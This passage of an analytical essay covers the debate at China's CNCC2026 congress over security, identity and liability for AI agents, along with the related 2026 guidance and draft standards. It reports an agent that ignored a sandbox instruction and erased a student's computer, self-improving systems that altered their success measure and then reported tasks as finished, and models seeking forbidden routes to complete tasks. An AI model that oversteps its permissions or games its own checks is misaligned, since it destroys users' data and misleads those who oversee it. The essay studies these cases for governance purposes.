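CCF has closer links to policy outside the forums. When it introduced Wang Guoyu as a chair of its ethics committee in 2020, it noted that she also advised Shanghai's national experimental zone for AI. The China Association for Science and Technology, which supervises CCF, was one of the eleven bodies behind the August 2025 draft on ethics review, according to CSET's translation. CCF members' views could have reached policymakers through Wang or the association, but it is unknown whether any did.

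No source shows that a CNCC forum changed a rule. CNCC2023 could not have influenced the Interim Measures, because it met more than three months after the regulator issued the final text. CNCC2025 may have influenced the 2026 measures, since it took place between the draft and the final version. Evidence of this would have to include a forum's written comments on the draft or a drafter's statement that the forum influenced the measures.

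## Who answers for AI agents: the debate at CNCC2026

Chinese regulators were still writing rules for AI agents when the 2026 congress discussed them. On 22 October, after the opening talks, the congress forum convened by Ren Kui covered "the security challenges of agents". Besides identity and responsibility, 杨 lists four subjects: how network architecture can support agents, how to evaluate their safety, how to rebuild security systems around them, and how a company that adopts them widely might lose control.

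Thematic forums on agent security and on AI safety governance followed the same afternoon. Press reports give no titles, chairs or speakers for them, so it is unclear what anyone argued there.

The best account of what people said at the congress is a China Youth Daily article of 30 October, *自主性不断增强 AI智能体如何守住安全边界* (李新玲, 2026). It covers six experts but doesn't say in which session each spoke. Most were probably on the panel, since their subjects match its questions. Each gets only a few sentences and none responds to another, so it is hard to tell where they disagreed.

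### Why agents are hard to control

Ren is executive deputy director of the State Key Laboratory of Blockchain and Data Security at Zhejiang University. He said that agents now act on their surroundings as well as exchange text, work through long tasks instead of single steps, and run without waiting for a user's next message. People already use them as personal assistants, in online marketing and in research. He said the new security problems arise in four areas: identity and interaction, reasoning and planning, memory and data, and tools and execution. These problems can compound, since a false entry in an agent's memory may lead to a bad plan, which the agent carries out with real tools.

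Xu Ke, a chair professor at Tsinghua University, described a case from his own group. A student asked an agent to reproduce a software vulnerability inside a sandbox, a sealed-off environment meant to contain damage. The agent instead tried it on the student's work computer, without permission, and erased all the data on it.

Wei Tao, a vice-president of Ant Group and its chief technology security officer, called agents clever but naive, and very easy to mislead. Attackers can reach an agent through the knowledge bases, databases and tools behind it. He also pointed out that agents work mainly through natural language, which is ambiguous and so poorly suited to setting exact limits on what they may do. He called for particular caution in specialised fields such as finance and medicine.

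Xiao Yajun, deputy head of Huawei's cybersecurity and privacy protection department, said that agents may form an unprecedented "ultra-complex system" and that the biggest challenge is keeping them within set bounds. The article does not mention any proposal from him for doing this.

Hu Xia, a leading scientist at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, distinguished risks within the model, such as hallucination (making things up) and opaque reasoning, from those that arise when people use agents for attacks or misuse them in high-risk fields. He argued, with a comparison to car seat belts, that users' awareness matters as much as technical protection. But users probably can't be as aware of the risks as the comparison implies. Drivers know whether they are wearing a belt, but Xu's student could hardly have known that the agent was about to ignore the sandbox.

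Wei and Xiao work for companies that sell or deploy agents. Wei's warning makes his own industry's products look less dependable, so it is not simple advertising. But Ant also has a stake in how the problem is solved. It co-organised a forum on agents and responsibility in Shanghai on 9 September, where both Wei and Ren spoke. 张雨亭 (2026) reports in *如何管行为、管关系？* that another Ant vice-president introduced two planned industry standards there, one on agents' identity and authorisation and the other on their security while running. A company that helps write such standards can steer them towards what it already does.

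### Yu Rui's argument for traceable identities

Yu Rui is a researcher at the First Research Institute of the Ministry of Public Security, the ministry in charge of the police. Of the six, only he is reported as addressing liability. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. An agent cannot bear legal liability.
2. Liability must therefore fall on the people, organisations, platforms or other parties behind it.
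3. Nobody can hold those parties liable without knowing which agent acted and who is behind it.
4. So agents need digital identities that others can recognise, verify and trace.

The third premise is not in the press report, but the conclusion needs it.

Chen Liang, dean of the AI law school at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, argued that an AI agent cannot be a subject of legal liability. According to 张雨亭, he said that an agent can decide without outside intervention but cannot understand the consequences of its acts or control its own behaviour. He was speaking at the Shanghai forum, which was not part of CNCC.

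A critic might reply that Yu's premise should not rest on understanding alone, because courts hold companies liable even though they have no minds either. But a company has assets to pay with, while an agent ordinarily owns nothing, so a judgment against an agent would leave the victim without compensation and might let the agent's owner escape liability. This supports Yu's premise even if agents come to understand consequences much better.

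The second premise is sound, but "people, organisations, platforms" is only a list of candidates, and legal disputes are usually about which of them has to pay.

The third premise holds in some cases but not in others. In the example of the agent that uses a payment system under an employee's login, a separate identity for the agent would show whether it or the employee moved the money. In Xu's case, everybody already knows whose agent it was, so an identity number would add nothing.

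Records that let investigators trace an agent can also reveal a great deal about its user, a drawback of traceability that the reported remarks leave out. A researcher at a police institute has a professional reason to value such records, and someone else would need to argue for limits on who may read them.

### Who should answer for the erased computer?

Chen proposed assigning responsibility according to control. He said that those who control a system's goals, risk thresholds, model training and output review should answer for it, along with those who can prevent the risk and those who benefit from the agent's conduct.

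Applying this criterion to Xu's case requires knowing how the student had set up the sandbox. 李新玲 takes the case to show that an agent can break through isolation, but the reported facts also allow a less dramatic explanation. The agent may have been running on the work computer with the student's ordinary permissions, and the student may only have told it to use the sandbox. In that case, it disobeyed an instruction but did not break out of anything. If the agent did escape from a sealed environment, the technical failure is much more serious.

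The student is the obvious candidate for blame in the first version. The student chose the task and the machine, and apparently gave the agent access to files it did not need. Reproducing a vulnerability is risky, and using a separate computer would have prevented the loss. But the student asked for the safe procedure, and the agent ignored the request.

Xu's own responsibility as supervisor depends on whether the laboratory's rules required separate machines and backups for such work, and whether anyone checked. The university might share the responsibility, because it benefits from the research and can pay for the equipment.

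The developer controlled the model's training and how the agent treats a user's limits. This control counts heavily under Chen's criterion because no user can retrain a commercial model. A developer could reasonably answer that it had warned users not to run the agent on a machine with valuable data. That answer would be weaker if the developer had also advertised the agent as safe for unsupervised work.

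A platform could be responsible only if it supplied the sandbox, hosted the agent or set its default permissions. It could then have blocked access to the work computer or asked for confirmation before a mass deletion. If the agent escaped from a sandbox that the platform had sold as secure, the platform would be the first party to investigate.

As I read the criterion, the laboratory bears most of the responsibility in the verbal-instruction version, and the developer bears some. A real escape would shift most of it to the developer and the sandbox's supplier. Chen's tests can also conflict, because the laboratory benefits from the experiment while the developer controls the training. The report of his talk does not say which test should prevail.

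Yu's proposal could still help supply the missing fact, but only if "traceable" means a record of the agent's actions as well as a registered name. A log of the permissions the agent had and the commands it ran would establish which version is true.

Zhao Zhiguo, a former chief engineer of the industry ministry, said at an internet security conference in mid-2026 that assigning responsibility remained a pressing problem when an agent signs contracts, makes transactions or uses resources on its own. He wanted rules that define the responsibilities of those who develop, deploy and operate agents (赖 and 黄, 2026, *筑牢智能体发展安全防线*). Xu's student would belong to at least one of these groups, and possibly two.

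### Can anyone enforce the "four nots"?

A speaker in one of the congress talks proposed four limits on AI, each paired with a freedom. 李新玲 gives the wording but doesn't name the speaker. The phrase "congress talk" suggests it was one of the 17 invited talks, but no available programme or preview links the proposal to a particular person.

| AI may | AI may not | A control outside the model |
|---|---|---|
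| Plan on its own | Rewrite its ultimate goals | Keep the task and the measure of success where the agent cannot edit them |
| Improve itself | Approve its own evolution | Require a person's approval before a new version runs |
| Use resources | Expand its own resources | Cap its computing power, money and accounts |
| Call tools | Widen its own permissions | Let another system grant or refuse access |

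The last column, which is not part of the proposal, applies an idea that Wei described in Shanghai as using deterministic structure to control non-deterministic intelligence. In his view of language, if the "four nots" are only sentences in an agent's instructions, the agent has to interpret them, and an attacker can try to change the interpretation. Wei cited research in which about 80 per cent of such prohibitions could be circumvented. 张雨亭 does not name the research or describe the test, so the figure may not apply to every agent, but even a much lower rate would be too high for a payment system.

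A fixed structure is ordinary software that checks an action before it happens. If an agent has no credentials for the student's work computer, the computer will reject its commands no matter how the agent interpreted the task. Limits on permissions and resources are the easiest to enforce this way, because companies already have passwords, quotas and spending caps for their staff.

Approving self-improvement is harder. A system can block installation of a new version until a person signs, but the signature offers little protection if that person can't understand the change. Ma Xingjun, who studies AI safety at Fudan University, raised this problem in an interview for 张静 (2026), *当AI开始自己升级自己，人类如何握住方向盘？*. When the code is complex and the analysis too long, he said, people can only ask the AI about it and cannot easily tell whether to trust the answer.

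The rule on ultimate goals is the hardest. In his research on self-improving AI, Ma found systems that changed the measure of whether a task was finished, then reported the task as finished. A developer can lock the file that contains the measure, but an agent may also act on a bad interpretation of a goal that nobody has edited. The phrase "ultimate goal" is also open to interpretation, so someone would have to decide when an agent's planning amounts to rewriting its goal.

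Xu's case shows a different gap. If the student's account allowed the agent to delete files, the agent did not widen its permissions. It may not have broken any of the "four nots", unless using the work computer counts as expanding its resources. The rule on permissions would work better if it limited an agent to what its current task requires, instead of everything its account allows.

Fixed structures also do not ensure that an agent makes good decisions within its permissions. Restricting access to the payment system, for example, does not help when an agent that is allowed to make payments pays the wrong supplier. Wei compared attacks to an acute illness and small errors of judgement to a chronic one, using a 2 per cent error rate as an example. At that rate, an agent that makes 50 decisions has about a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one wrong, if errors are independent.

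People can also badly build the structures that constrain an agent. *AI越界警示* (Xinhua Daily Telegraph, 2026) reports that some recent cases of AI systems exceeding their authority came from misconfigured environments, while in others the models themselves looked for a forbidden route to complete a task. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, reproduced attacks on real systems by some leading models under particular test conditions. The newspaper cautions that some tests had switched off the safeguards of public products, and that such behaviour does not prove a general loss of control. Wei's approach still looks more dependable than written instructions alone, but an organisation would have to test its structures against an agent that tries to get round them.

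### The 2026 guidance and draft standards

China's main policy document on agents is the Implementation Opinions of 8 May 2026, from the internet regulator, the state planning commission and the industry ministry. It defines agents as systems that can autonomously perceive, remember, decide, interact and act. In the Sinocism newsletter's translation, it makes safety and reliability bottom-line requirements and calls for tools to detect, block and reverse non-compliant behaviour. This is close to Wei's position, since such tools act on what an agent does and need not rely on the agent understanding a rule.

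The regulator's reasons also resemble the speakers' worries. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) attributes privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control to agents' high autonomy and permissions. It also cites the government's 2027 target of more than 70 per cent adoption for agents, smart devices and similar applications. Officials therefore want both tighter control and very rapid adoption, and Wei's caution about finance and medicine may be hard to reconcile with the second aim.

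China already has written guidance for part of the identity system that Yu called for. 祝嫣然 (2026), in *智能体互联网从概念走向落地*, describes a national series on how agents connect, which includes identity codes, accounts, credentials and authentication. Companies need not follow the series, because its GB/Z prefix marks it as guidance. It can help one agent check another, but it doesn't settle who pays when both are genuine and something still goes wrong.

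The closest counterpart to the "four nots" is a May 2026 technical guideline on the ethics and safety of AI applications. According to the World Internet Conference (2026), the guideline states that leadership over AI belongs to humans and calls for human judgement, supervision, intervention and correction at key stages. It is broader and less definite than the "four nots". An engineer could write a test for "may not widen its own permissions" more easily than for "leadership belongs to humans".

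In July 2026 the national standards authority approved a project for a mandatory standard, "Basic security requirements for agent applications", and drafting was still under way in September. In *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项*, 宜欣 (2026) names loss of control over permissions, misuse of tools and drift from the user's intent among the risks that prompted the standard. The standard is meant to turn general safety limits into requirements that inspectors can test. The lead drafters are the state-owned telecoms company China Mobile, an electronics standards institute and the national computer emergency centre.

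Other controls will apply before an agent reaches its users. In November, *划界立规引导AI健康发展* (中经评论, 2026) welcomed an industry ministry notice on network access for devices with built-in agents. According to Zhao Jingwu's *合理配置智能体应用中网络安全保护义务* (2026), a new national plan also calls for better assessment and filing of agents. This would extend to agents an approach already used in the Interim Measures. Zhao argues that agents' security is not only a private matter for companies and users, because when agents are widely adopted, one failure can harm the whole industry.

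None of this shows that CNCC influenced the rules or that the speakers were responding to them. The Implementation Opinions and the start of work on the mandatory standard both came before the congress, but no speaker cites either in the press reports. The planned standard concerns products and services for the public, so it could cover a commercial agent like the one Xu's student may have used, but probably not one the laboratory built for its own experiments.
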